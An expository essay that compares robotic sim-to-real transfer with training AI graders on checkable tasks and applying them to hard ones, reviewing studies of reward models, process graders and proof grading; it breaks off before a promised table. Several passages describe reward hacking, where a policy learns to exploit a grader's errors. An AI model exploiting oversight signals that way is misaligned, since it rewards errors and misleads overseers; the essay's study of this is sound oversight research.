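# Lessons from robotic sim-to-real transfer for training AI graders on easy tasks and using them on hard ones

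## Robots trained in simulation and graders trained on checkable tasks

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's software in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical machine. Simulated practice is cheap, and falls do no damage. But no simulator matches the world exactly, so software that works in simulation often fails on a real robot. Roboticists have spent decades learning how to reduce these failures.

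People who train AI systems face a similar problem. They use one model to score or criticize another's answers, and they can train the scoring model only on tasks where someone can determine which answers are right. But they want to use it on tasks where nobody can. They may be able to learn something from robotics, though it is not obvious how much.

### Why robots learn in simulators

A robot's *policy* is the learned rule it uses to choose actions based on its sensor readings. A language model in training also has a policy, which is its rule for choosing what to write. Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a reward function scores the results and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Tobin, Fong and colleagues pointed out in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that this can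 take millions of tries, which could mean thousands of hours on a physical robot, and that random tries can be dangerous.

Robots can get the same practice easily in simulation. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, and credit simulation with a key role in producing drone-racing policies that beat human champions. Simulators also supply labels automatically, as Shi points out in the 2026 lecture slides *Sim2Real Robot Learning*. The program sets the position of every object in a simulated room, so nobody has to measure it.

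The *reality gap* is the accumulation of small differences between the simulator and the real world that makes simulator-trained policies fail. For example, a battery's voltage sags under load, so the motors deliver less torque than the simulator predicted. An object bends where the simulator modeled it as rigid. A rendered image lacks the lens flare of a real camera. Shi distinguishes parametric mismatches, where the simulator represents an effect but uses the wrong value for something like mass or friction, from non-parametric ones, where the simulator leaves out an effect, such as complex aerodynamics or tire behavior. Adjusting the simulator's existing parameters can't add a missing effect.

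Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the *performance gap*, which is the absolute difference between a policy's expected total reward in simulation and in reality. Only the performance gap has to be small. A policy can transfer from a very inaccurate simulator if it does not depend on the inaccurate parts. It can also fail after training in a fairly accurate one if it scored well by exploiting situations where the simulated physics breaks down.

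A related measure, the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient* (SRCC), shows how useful a simulator is for comparing policies. Engineers run several policies in both settings and compute the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation near 1 means the policy that does better in simulation will usually do better in reality, while a simulator with a correlation near 0 is little help in choosing between policies.

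Engineers can address the gap in several ways. In *system identification*, they measure the real robot and set the simulator's parameters to match. This is slow and error-prone, and it cannot add effects that the simulator doesn't model. In *domain randomization*, they train a policy on many randomly altered versions of the simulator instead of trying to find the right parameter values. They hope that the real world will resemble one more version. Each property they deliberately vary, such as lighting or friction, is a *variation factor*. Engineers can also collect data from the real robot and continue training on it, mix it with simulated data, or use it to learn a correction to the simulator's predictions. *Zero-shot transfer* means using a policy in the real world without training it on any real-world data.

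### An example: finding objects on a table

Tobin and colleagues gave an early, clear demonstration of domain randomization. They trained neural networks to locate objects on a table from a single camera image. Each network detected one of eight simple shapes, such as a cone, a cube or a pyramid.

All the labeled training images came from a renderer that was not designed to be realistic. The researchers covered every surface in random flat colors, gradients or checker patterns. They also randomized the lights, the camera's position and angle, the objects' positions, and the number of irrelevant objects on the table, from zero to ten. Since the target's color changed from image to image, the detector could identify it only by shape and size.

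Then they took 480 webcam pictures of a real table, lining each target object up with a grid on the tabletop to get its true position. The detectors were off by about 1.5 cm on average, three to five times their error on simulated images (0.3 to 0.5 cm). That was still accurate enough for a robot using two of the better detectors to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, many of them in heavy clutter.

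Most of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of real photographs, so they had not learned only from simulation. But the pretraining does not seem to have been essential. With enough simulated images, networks that started from random weights did nearly as well, and they did better on some objects.

The researchers also varied the training setup one element at a time. Random noise in the images made almost no difference, but using fewer than 1,000 textures made the detectors markedly worse. Training without irrelevant objects raised the average error on a lone object only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm, but raised it from 1.8 to 7.2 cm when there were other objects on the real table. A test that used only lone objects would have missed this defect almost entirely.

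The experiment used one table of fixed height and a handful of plain shapes, so it does not show that randomization works in general, though it is the method in its purest form. Tobin and colleagues assumed they had no real data during training, so they could not check along the way whether a detector was overfitting to the simulator. Held-out simulated images would not have revealed this, because they came from the same simulator.

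### What a grader does

A *grader* is a model that scores or criticizes another model's answers. Its score, label or criticism is an *oversight signal*, which developers use to train, select or monitor the other model. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026) surveys about 150 "verifiers" for robot policies and defines a verifier as a function that takes a context and a candidate behavior and returns a score. The definition also fits a language-model grader if the behavior is a written answer.

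The most familiar grader is the reward model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, in which people choose between answers to the same request and the reward model learns to predict their choices. In the 2023 preprint of that paper, the model gives each answer a score, r(A) or r(B), and the predicted probability that a person prefers B is σ(r(B) − r(A)), where the function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half.

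For problems with several steps of reasoning, an *outcome reward model* scores only whether the whole solution is right, while a *process reward model* scores each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, explains that outcome scores are easy to obtain where a checker exists but don't locate the mistake. Step scores do locate it, but they are harder to collect and easier to game if badly specified. Other graders include the *critic*, which writes out what is wrong with an answer, and the *probe*, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input instead of its words.

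The simplest way to use a grader's scores is to select among answers. In best-of-n, one of several methods described in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In weighted voting, the developer adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same final answer. Suppose three solutions end in 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and a fourth ends in 15 with a score of 0.9. A plain majority vote picks 12. The weighted vote picks 15, by 0.9 to 0.6, so the result is correct only if the grader was right about the fourth solution.

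The score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The grader then has the same role as a simulated robot's reward function, and its mistakes can shape the trained model's behavior.

### Where reliable labels run out

A *checkable task* is one where people can reliably tell whether an answer is right. The literature calls such tasks "easy", which is a little misleading because a competition problem with a known numerical answer is checkable however hard it is to solve. Most checkable tasks come from mathematics and code. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the evidence for scalable rewards is also concentrated in these two fields.

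A *hard task* is one that people can't reliably check. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No reviewer could confidently tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. People are also unreliable on much smaller tasks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that PhD holders and PhD students err as much as 40% of the time on some specialized physics questions with objective answers.

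Paying for more labels helps with random errors, which tend to cancel, but errors in labels are often not random. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about the safety of a more advanced one. If most reviewers share a blind spot, a thousand reviews will contain it too. Worse, a model trained on their approval will tend to make the mistakes they don't catch.

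One option is to train a model on tasks that people can check and rely on what it learns to carry over to tasks they can't. *Easy-to-hard generalization* is how well a model trained only on easier tasks performs on harder ones. Sun and colleagues trained graders on the easier levels of a mathematics benchmark and used them on the harder ones.

*Weak-to-strong generalization* is a different idea with a confusingly similar name. Here the training tasks may be as hard as the target tasks, but the labels come from an unreliable source. Burns and colleagues had a small language model label a set of examples, errors included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how far the larger model rose above its teacher, using the performance gap recovered (PGR):

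PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the bad labels. When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4, the PGR was typically about one half on standard language tasks. The result was poor on reward modeling, the one task in the study that consisted of training a grader, where the PGR was usually about a tenth.

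Easy-to-hard generalization starts from correct labels on unrepresentative tasks, whereas weak-to-strong generalization starts from representative tasks with some wrong labels. Usage is not settled. *Trust Functions* (2026) counts easy-to-hard as one domain of weak-to-strong, while *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) lists them as separate approaches. The two are related because a weak teacher tends to be right about easy examples and wrong about hard ones. The distinction is still useful for a comparison with robots. Sim-to-real transfer resembles easy-to-hard generalization because a simulator's labels are exact but its scenes are unlike the real world.

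### How the two problems correspond

| Robotics | AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Policy or detector trained in simulation | Grader trained on checkable tasks |
| Simulator | Checkable tasks |
| Real world | Hard tasks |
| Simulator parameters, such as friction or lighting | Task properties, such as subject, answer length or type of error |
| Real trials | Expert labels on hard tasks |

Each row of the table infers something about graders from a finding about robots, and each inference still needs a matching experiment on graders. No published work seems to have drawn out the comparison. The closely related *SimVerity* (2026) measures whether a simulator's "pass" verdict on an AI agent that controls household devices still holds on the real devices. But it concerns physical deployment, where anyone can check the result, such as whether a stove is off.

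The analogy is looser in some rows than in others. An engineer can change the friction in a simulator without changing anything else, but changing the subject of a question also changes the vocabulary, length and typical errors. An engineer can also randomize friction over a range that includes the real value, whereas a training set of checkable tasks cannot include tasks that people are unable to check, which may limit how much of the target it can cover.

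The row on real trials needs a caveat, because physical success is not always easy to establish. Wan and colleagues note that it often has to be inferred from imperfect sensors, and they find that verifiers tend to be less trustworthy when their verdicts come earlier, more often and with less effort. Still, a roboticist who doubts a verdict can usually go and look. The analogy is weakest here, because people can see a robot fall but may not be able to see a grader's error on a hard task.

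Researchers get around this by experimenting on stand-ins for hard tasks, such as the upper levels of a mathematics benchmark. These have known answers, so a grader's errors can be measured, and they count as hard only because the researchers withhold the answers from training. Bowkis and colleagues suggest other stand-ins that may be closer to real hard tasks: questions that an expert can judge but a non-expert cannot, and research problems whose solutions appeared only after the model's training cutoff. It is a further assumption that a grader would have the same error rate on tasks without known answers.

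## How well graders trained on easy tasks judge hard ones

Researchers have found conflicting results on how well training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones. One group found that it worked nearly as well as training on the hard tasks. Another found that it could make a model perform worse than no training. The groups trained different things and counted different tasks as hard, which explains much of the conflict. All of them used stand-ins for hard tasks.

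### Answering hard questions after training on easy ones

In 2024, Hase and colleagues reported that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. The researchers sorted them by seven measures of difficulty, including grade level, expert rating and the number of reasoning steps in the solution.

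They summarized the results with the *supervision gap recovered* (SGR):

SGR = (easy − unsupervised) ÷ (hard − unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" is for a model trained on easy questions, "hard" for a model trained on hard questions, and "unsupervised" for a model given no training examples. Suppose the untrained model gets 50% of the hard questions right, the easy-trained model 58% and the hard-trained model 60%. The easy-trained model gained 8 of the 10 points that the hard-trained model gained, so the SGR is 80%. The formula resembles the PGR from weak-to-strong generalization, but its baseline is an untrained model instead of a weak teacher. A high SGR does not mean high accuracy, since even the hard-trained model in this example gets 40% of the hard questions wrong.

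With Llama-2-70b, an open model from Meta, the SGR was between 70% and 100% on all six human measures of difficulty. In the main experiments, the "training" consisted only of putting eight or ten solved examples in the model's prompt. Ten high-school questions can hardly teach a model college physics, and Hase and colleagues concluded that the examples mostly draw out knowledge the model already has.

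The benefit shrank as the training examples got easier. On college-level questions, high-school examples worked about as well as college examples, while eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%. The eighth- and third-grade questions came from a different benchmark, so part of the drop may have causes other than difficulty. Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions during pretraining, so some of the apparent transfer may have been memorization.

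Easy data can even be the better choice when hard labels are expensive or unreliable. Hase and colleagues assumed that hard questions cost twice as much to label, and found that spending a fixed budget on easy questions usually gave higher accuracy on hard ones. They then introduced errors into the labels, at twice the rate in the hard data. On the college-level questions, training on easy data worked better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Error rates that high are plausible for specialized questions.

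Most of this evidence concerns models that answer questions. But the cost and noise experiments used a linear probe that scored each multiple-choice answer and picked the highest-scoring one, which makes it a simple grader. Its task was easier than that of most graders because the wrong answers were fixed in advance and no model had written them to get a high score.

### Graders trained on easier competition problems

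Sun and colleagues tested full-scale graders using MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. They trained the graders on solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3 and treated levels 4 and 5 as the hard tasks. The test set had 500 problems from all five levels.

They compared an outcome reward model, a process reward model that learned from human labels, and an *outcome and process reward model*, which learned from both kinds of label. The researchers measured the accuracy of 7-billion-parameter versions on balanced sets of examples, where guessing would score about 50%:

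| Grader | Accuracy on steps | Accuracy on final outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Process | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| Combined | 79.8% | 74.4% |

The combined grader was also the best at selecting answers. It had no clear advantage on a second dataset, perhaps because that dataset's step labels were already derived automatically from final answers.

For weighted voting, the researchers weighted each solution by the product of its step scores. One level-5 problem describes a robot that takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer and 90 seconds to travel down a hallway, and asks for the hallway's length in meters. A model answered 36 in 139 solutions, apparently by mixing up hours and seconds. It gave the correct answer, 10, in 99, so a plain majority vote would have been wrong. But the grader had given most of the wrong solutions very low scores, so their weights added up to 11.3,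 compared with 23.7 for the correct ones.

Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by more on the hard levels. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain on harder tasks at 8 to 10%. This is the best evidence that a grader trained on easy tasks can be useful on harder ones. Majority voting also left more room for improvement on the hard problems, so the larger gain there doesn't mean the grader was more accurate on them.

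The reinforcement learning results are weaker than they look. Sun and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate solutions to easy problems. They then trained it on problems from all levels, using only the grader's score as the reward on hard ones. On their better dataset, the model reached 34.0% accuracy over the whole test set, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier result, which came from a model trained on answers at every level.

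But most of the improvement was on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, and on the other dataset from 12.2% to 14.9%. The published percentages imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the model solved roughly three more hard problems in the first case and seven more in the second. Some of that improvement didn't depend on grading hard answers. A model trained only on easy problems, and rewarded only for correct final answers, scored 15.3% and 14.1% on the hard ones. Adding the grader and the hard questions gained about two more problems in each case.

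With a second training algorithm, iterative DPO, the model scored lower on hard problems after training on graded answers to them (10.7%) than after training on easy problems alone (16.0%). Reinforcement learning needs a more robust grader than voting does because the policy can learn to exploit the grader's errors (reward hacking).

The researchers also trained an outcome grader on introductory programming problems and used it to choose among 16 programs for harder ones. With 34-billion-parameter models, the chosen program passed every test on 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% when the model wrote a single program. At least one of the 16 programs was correct on 18.3% of these problems, so the grader picked a correct program in more than half of the cases where one existed. That share was 68% on introductory problems and 38% on competition problems. The evidence for a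 steady decline is weak, because the competition figure is three problems out of eight and the 7-billion-parameter grader picked a correct program about half the time at every level. Correct programs are also rarer among the candidates on hard problems, which makes them harder to pick out.

### Training on one level of difficulty at a time

A year later, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They suspected that earlier studies disagreed partly because those studies relied on human ratings of difficulty. So they used public leaderboard results from 4,354 to 5,870 language models on each of six benchmarks to work out which questions were hard for the models.

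To do this they used the *Rasch model*, a standard tool in educational testing. It treats each language model as a student:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ_j − β_i)))

Here θ_j is the model's ability and β_i is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is about 88% if its ability is two units above the difficulty and about 12% if it is two units below. This is the same function σ as in the reward-model formula. A fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that together best fit the record of right and wrong answers. A question therefore counts as very hard if even the strongest models tend to miss it.

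Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They trained a model on one bin and compared its accuracy on the other nine before and after training. They repeated this for every bin and for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Training helped most on difficulty bins close to the one the model had trained on. The benefit shrank with distance, and in the farthest bins accuracy could fall below that of the untrained model. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, a model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighboring bins, but its accuracy dropped quickly from the middle of the range upward. Transfer from hard questions to easy ones was no more reliable. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest bins got worse at the easy questions. There were some exceptions. On grade-school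 word problems, for example, training carried over moderately well for one family of models, though hardly at all for another.

These experiments cast doubt on the broad claim that training on easy problems is enough. But they trained answerers, not graders, so they do not contradict the finding that a grader trained on easy problems can improve a vote on harder ones. Sun and colleagues had already reported that answerers generalized less well than graders.

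The studies by Hase and colleagues and by Kordi and colleagues also differed in ways that could lead to different results. Hase and colleagues worked mainly with a base model, one without further training to follow instructions, which can improve a lot from a few examples. Kordi and colleagues started with models that could already follow instructions and adjusted all the parameters over five passes through the data. Their training therefore had less room to improve the models and more chance of damaging existing abilities. They also reported changes in accuracy instead of the share of a gap recovered. If training on hard questions would have helped only a little, easy training could add almost nothing to accuracy and still have a high SGR.

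Human ratings of difficulty were a poor guide to which questions were hard for models. Kordi and colleagues compared their estimates of difficulty for models with school grade, expert ratings, question length and other measures, and found that most of the correlations were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in MATH. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty in grade-school word problems, but −0.08 in MATH. Both an "easy" training set and a "hard" test set chosen by people may therefore contain many questions whose difficulty for models doesn't match the label.

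### Finding errors in olympiad-level solutions

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lets researchers compare the same grader's accuracy on problem sets of different difficulty. It contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions written by language models. The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH, and two collections with many olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. The grader had to find that step or report that every step was correct.

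The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the grader's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones, so a grader can't score well by favoring one verdict. If it approves everything, it gets 100% on the flawless solutions and 0% on the flawed ones, and its F1 is 0.

The table includes a later process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with scores from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025). The prompted critics are general-purpose models that were told to check the solution but not specially trained as graders.

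| Grader | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Prompted critic | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 |
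| GPT-4o | Prompted critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini | Prompted critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Every grader did worse on the olympiad-level collections than on grade-school problems. Narrow training can't explain the whole drop, because the prompted critics did worse too. Some of it must come from hard problems being harder to grade.

Skywork-PRM-7B, a specialized grader, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, both scored about 70 on GSM8K. On Omni-MATH, the specialized grader scored 50 points lower and the general-purpose model 28 points lower. The extra 22-point drop may come from the specialized grader's training, but the comparison is rough because the models also differ in size and the general-purpose one could reason at length and vote over eight attempts. Some of the drop may also come from the cutoff used to label Skywork's step scores "right" or "wrong",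 which Zheng and colleagues chose because it worked best on GSM8K. If scores run higher or lower on Omni-MATH's olympiad problems, that cutoff will be wrong there even if the grader still ranks good steps above bad ones.

The source of the training labels also seems to matter. Math-Shepherd's labels were generated automatically by estimating how likely each step was to lead to the correct final answer. This method assumes that steps on the way to a correct answer are usually sound. Zheng and colleagues found that this assumption holds less often on harder problems. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained a flawed step in GSM8K, 18.8% in MATH, 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four.

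The grader trained on PRM800K, a dataset with human labels on every step, scored about twice as high as Math-Shepherd on the olympiad-level problems. It was trained on fewer samples, 264,000 compared with 445,000 according to *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*. It also started from a different base model, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. More data does not reliably prevent a drop in scores on harder problems. Another grader, trained on about 860,000 samples, fell from 62.4 on GSM8K to 25.2 on Omni-MATH.

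The true decline could be larger than these scores suggest, because the benchmark probably leaves out many of the solutions that a grader would find hardest to judge. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise but still had to give them reference solutions, because the annotators hesitated over the harder problems. The researchers discarded a solution when up to five annotators could not produce three matching verdicts, which removed about 30% of the solutions. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three annotators agreed on 66.7% in GSM8K but only 47.8% in Omni-MATH.

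An F1 score doesn't show whether a grader is missing more errors or rejecting more correct work. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured these separately. They had 15 models judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, without seeing the correct answers. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. As problems got harder, the graders accepted fewer of the correct solutions, but their ability to reject incorrect ones showed no clear trend. Errors were harder to catch when a stronger model had written the solution.

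Both effects are likely to matter in oversight, since developers would use graders on hard tasks and on the work of their strongest models. A grader that rejects good answers to hard problems wastes effort and gives a poor training signal, but a grader that misses a strong model's errors is more dangerous because it rewards those errors.

Graders seem to hold up better when they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues compared two graders built on the same base model, both familiar with grade-school problems but not with MATH problems. Using the reasoning grader to choose among 32 solutions to each MATH problem gave 44.6% accuracy, compared with about 39% for a grader that only output a score. Stronger models also hold up better, though their accuracy still falls on harder problems. When Liu and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 whether solutions were correct, it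 was right 96.5% of the time on MATH problems and 84.5% on OlympiadBench, while GPT-4o fell from 88.9% to 70.1%. On programming problems, o3 was right 92.9% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%.

### Grading proofs with and without a reference solution

Most of these tests use problems whose final answers a program can check. Proofs resemble hard tasks more closely because someone has to judge the argument itself.

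Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested models as graders of solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They took correct proofs, inserted subtle errors, and had experts grade the results from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement. Two experts grading independently reached 0.76.

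No model reached 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53. The average difference between the two conditions was smaller, about 0.06, partly because some small models could not follow the reference and did better without it.

Training helped mainly when the grader had a reference. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on a large set of artificially flawed proofs raised its agreement with the assigned grades from 0.02 to 0.35 when it had a reference and marking scheme, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 when it didn't. A 27-billion-parameter model improved from 0.36 to 0.47 with the reference, and from −0.11 to 0.06, still close to chance, without it.

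The main test set was small, with 48 solutions to six problems, and inserted errors may differ from the ones that models make on their own. The models included Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and newer ones may grade better. But other evidence also suggests that the reference matters. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared judges on 1,000 expert-graded olympiad proofs and gave every judge a reference solution. The best cheap open-weight models agreed with the experts' pass/fail verdicts about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. Earlier work on a similar question had found cheap judges about 10% less accurate. They probably did better here because the reference gave them part of what they would otherwise have had to work out.

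A grader that has a correct proof can work largely by comparing answers with it, which makes the task closer to a checkable one. A truly hard task has no reference solution. Ospanov and colleagues point out that reviewers of new theorems and open-ended scientific work have neither a reference proof nor a marking scheme, and that writing a good scheme without a solution is an open problem. A grader's score without a reference is therefore more relevant to how it would do on research.

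### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Sun and colleagues measured whether the grader improved a vote, while Zheng and colleagues measured whether each verdict was right. A grader can lose a lot of accuracy and still improve a vote, because it only has to score correct solutions somewhat higher than incorrect ones on average. Tobin and colleagues' object detectors similarly lost accuracy on real images but were still good enough for the robot. Such a grader could be useful for ranking answers but unsafe as the only check on whether to accept one.

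Transfer also depends on the size of the gap between training and test tasks, which is small between levels 3 and 4 of a single benchmark and large between grade-school and olympiad problems. In studies of models that answer questions, transfer is better when the gap is smaller. Hase and colleagues found weaker transfer from third-grade training questions than from high-school ones, and Kordi and colleagues found that transfer weakened as the difficulty bins grew further apart. The graders in ProcessBench fit the same pattern, although their scores don't separate the effect of the gap from the greater difficulty of grading hard problems.

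It is less clear how much easier it is to train a grader than an answerer. Some tasks are easy to check but hard to solve, such as finding the prime factors of a large number. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines a verifier as a model that scores every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by at least some fixed margin, and argues formally that a model can learn to do this without learning to produce correct answers.

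Liu and colleagues found that models which solve more mathematics and coding problems are generally better at judging solutions to them. GPT-4o was an exception. It solved only 13.1% of the problems from a 2024 competition, against 59.4% for DeepSeek-V3, but was slightly better at judging solutions. Zhou and colleagues found that the link depends on difficulty. On easy problems, a grader's own problem-solving ability made little difference. On medium ones, better solvers were steadily better graders, and on the hardest ones ability helped only above a threshold. A grader that has to work out the answer before it can judge someone else's has the same trouble with hard tasks as an answerer does. The poor results on proofs without a reference suggest that graders often have to do this. A direct test would be to train graders, instead of answerers, on each of the ten bins that Kordi and colleagues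 made.

The studies use "hard" to mean either hard for people or hard for models, and both matter for oversight. Difficulty for people determines which tasks have reliable labels, but difficulty for models may have more effect on how well the training transfers. Sun and colleagues split their problems by human ratings, so some of their level-5 problems may have been no harder for the model than the level-3 problems it trained on. In that case, their results would overstate how well graders judge tasks that are harder for the model than those they trained on. A task could also be too hard for people to check but similar, for the model, to tasks that people can check. A grader might then do better than the human ratings suggest.

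A developer can't tell from human ratings alone which of these situations applies. They can't tell directly from the Rasch model either, because using it requires knowing whether each answer was right. Zhou and colleagues found the same trends when they replaced their measure of difficulty with an estimate that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. That kind of estimate could at least be computed for tasks that nobody can check.

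## Can training cover the hard tasks at all?

Domain randomization rests on a condition that hard tasks seem to break. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, write out the quantity that training minimizes:

average loss = E_ξ [ E_x [ ℓ(f(x), y) ] ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ) and x drawn from p(x | ξ)

Here E means an average, and ξ is one setting of the simulator's parameters, such as a particular table height and lamp position. The engineer chooses the distribution p(ξ) of settings. The simulator produces an observation x, such as an image, and the loss ℓ measures how far the model's output f(x) is from the correct output y. Training minimizes the average loss over all the settings.

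The randomized images don't have to look realistic overall, but the randomized simulator should be able to produce anything the robot might observe in the real world. This is the *coverage condition*, and a network can fail badly when its training doesn't meet it. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to estimate a cube's orientation from camera images. Without randomization, the network's error was 4.0° on simulated images and 128.8° on real ones. With randomization, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

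A robot can interpolate, because the real friction lies somewhere between two values it has practiced with. Graders seem unable to do the same. However much a developer varies the checkable tasks, none of them will be a hard task, so a grader has to extrapolate.

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) makes a similar worry precise for models that learn by copying an expert. If the situations the expert meets in the new environment never occur in the training environment, even unlimited demonstrations can't determine what the expert would do there. Many rules fit the training data perfectly but disagree elsewhere. For example, one grader might reject invalid arguments, while another rejects arguments that a competent reviewer would think are invalid. They give the same verdicts wherever reviewers are reliable, so we can't use labels from checkable tasks to distinguish them.

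Goel and colleagues propose a method that compares the model with a small set of other rules that also fit the training data, and stops the model when any of them disagrees with it. The method chooses these rules using recordings of the expert in the new environment that show the situations but not the expert's actions. Unlabeled hard tasks could serve the same purpose for a grader. The method guarantees that the model will rarely stop in the training environment and that, in the new one, it will do about as well as the expert until it stops. It doesn't guarantee that the model will act often in the new environment, so a grader built this way might be safe but abstain on most of the tasks the developer wanted it for.

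Still, the objection would also rule out robotic transfer that worked, because robots don't strictly meet the coverage condition either. Real cameras produce lens flare and other effects that were missing from the crude renderer Tobin and colleagues used, and their detectors still worked. Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on their robot hand, tied some of its fingers together and covered it with a blanket, none of which had been part of its training. It could still turn the cube and rotate its faces several times, though they didn't measure how often it failed.

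Training apparently has to cover the properties that determine the right output, but it can miss many others. A grader's performance on hard tasks therefore depends largely on whether the same properties make an answer right or wrong on those tasks as on checkable ones.

### What theory adds

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, proved limits on how much reward a policy can lose when it moves from simulation to the real world. They treat the simulator as a set of versions, one of which matches the real world. At the start of each training episode, the algorithm picks a version at random, and the policy's input doesn't include which one. This loss, the sim-to-real gap, is the expected total reward of the best possible policy for the real world minus the trained policy's expected total reward there. The reward at each step is between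 0 and 1, so over H steps the gap can't exceed H.

Part of the proof is simple enough to follow in full. Suppose there are M versions, and some policy loses at most C in each of them compared with the best policy for that version. Its losses over all the versions add up to at most M × C. Domain randomization finds the policy with the best average, so that policy's losses can't add up to more. But they could all fall on a single version, and that version could be the real world:

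gap ≤ M × C

With 100 versions and C = 1, a policy could lose 1 on average across the training versions and 100 in reality, so a good average guarantees little about any particular version.

Friction and other physical parameters vary continuously, so training will almost never draw the exact real value. For this case the bound becomes:

gap ≤ C ÷ ν + L × ε

Here ν is the probability that training draws a version within a distance ε of the real world, and L limits how fast the policy's total reward can change between versions that close together. If one draw in a hundred is close enough, the first term is 100 × C. The coverage objection corresponds to ν falling toward zero, where the bound grows without limit, and at zero there is no guarantee.

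The bound is useful only if some policy has a small C, which requires memory. A policy that remembers earlier steps in the episode can work out which version it is in and adapt. Chen and colleagues showed that the gap then grows roughly with the square root of H. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the bound by about ten, so the loss per step falls to about a tenth. If every pair of versions differs detectably somewhere, the gap grows even more slowly, with a power of the logarithm of H. A policy without memory can't identify the version, and in the worst case its loss per step doesn't fall.

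Memory would probably help a grader less than it helps a robot. A robot can push a cube and learn about friction and weight from how it moves, but a grader that reads an answer and returns one score gets no response. The grader could get some evidence by running code or asking the other model questions, but it would still need to know what a correct answer looks like in the new setting. The robot doesn't have this problem because its goal is the same in every version.

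The guarantees depend on several assumptions, and the last column of this table is an inference from what graders do:

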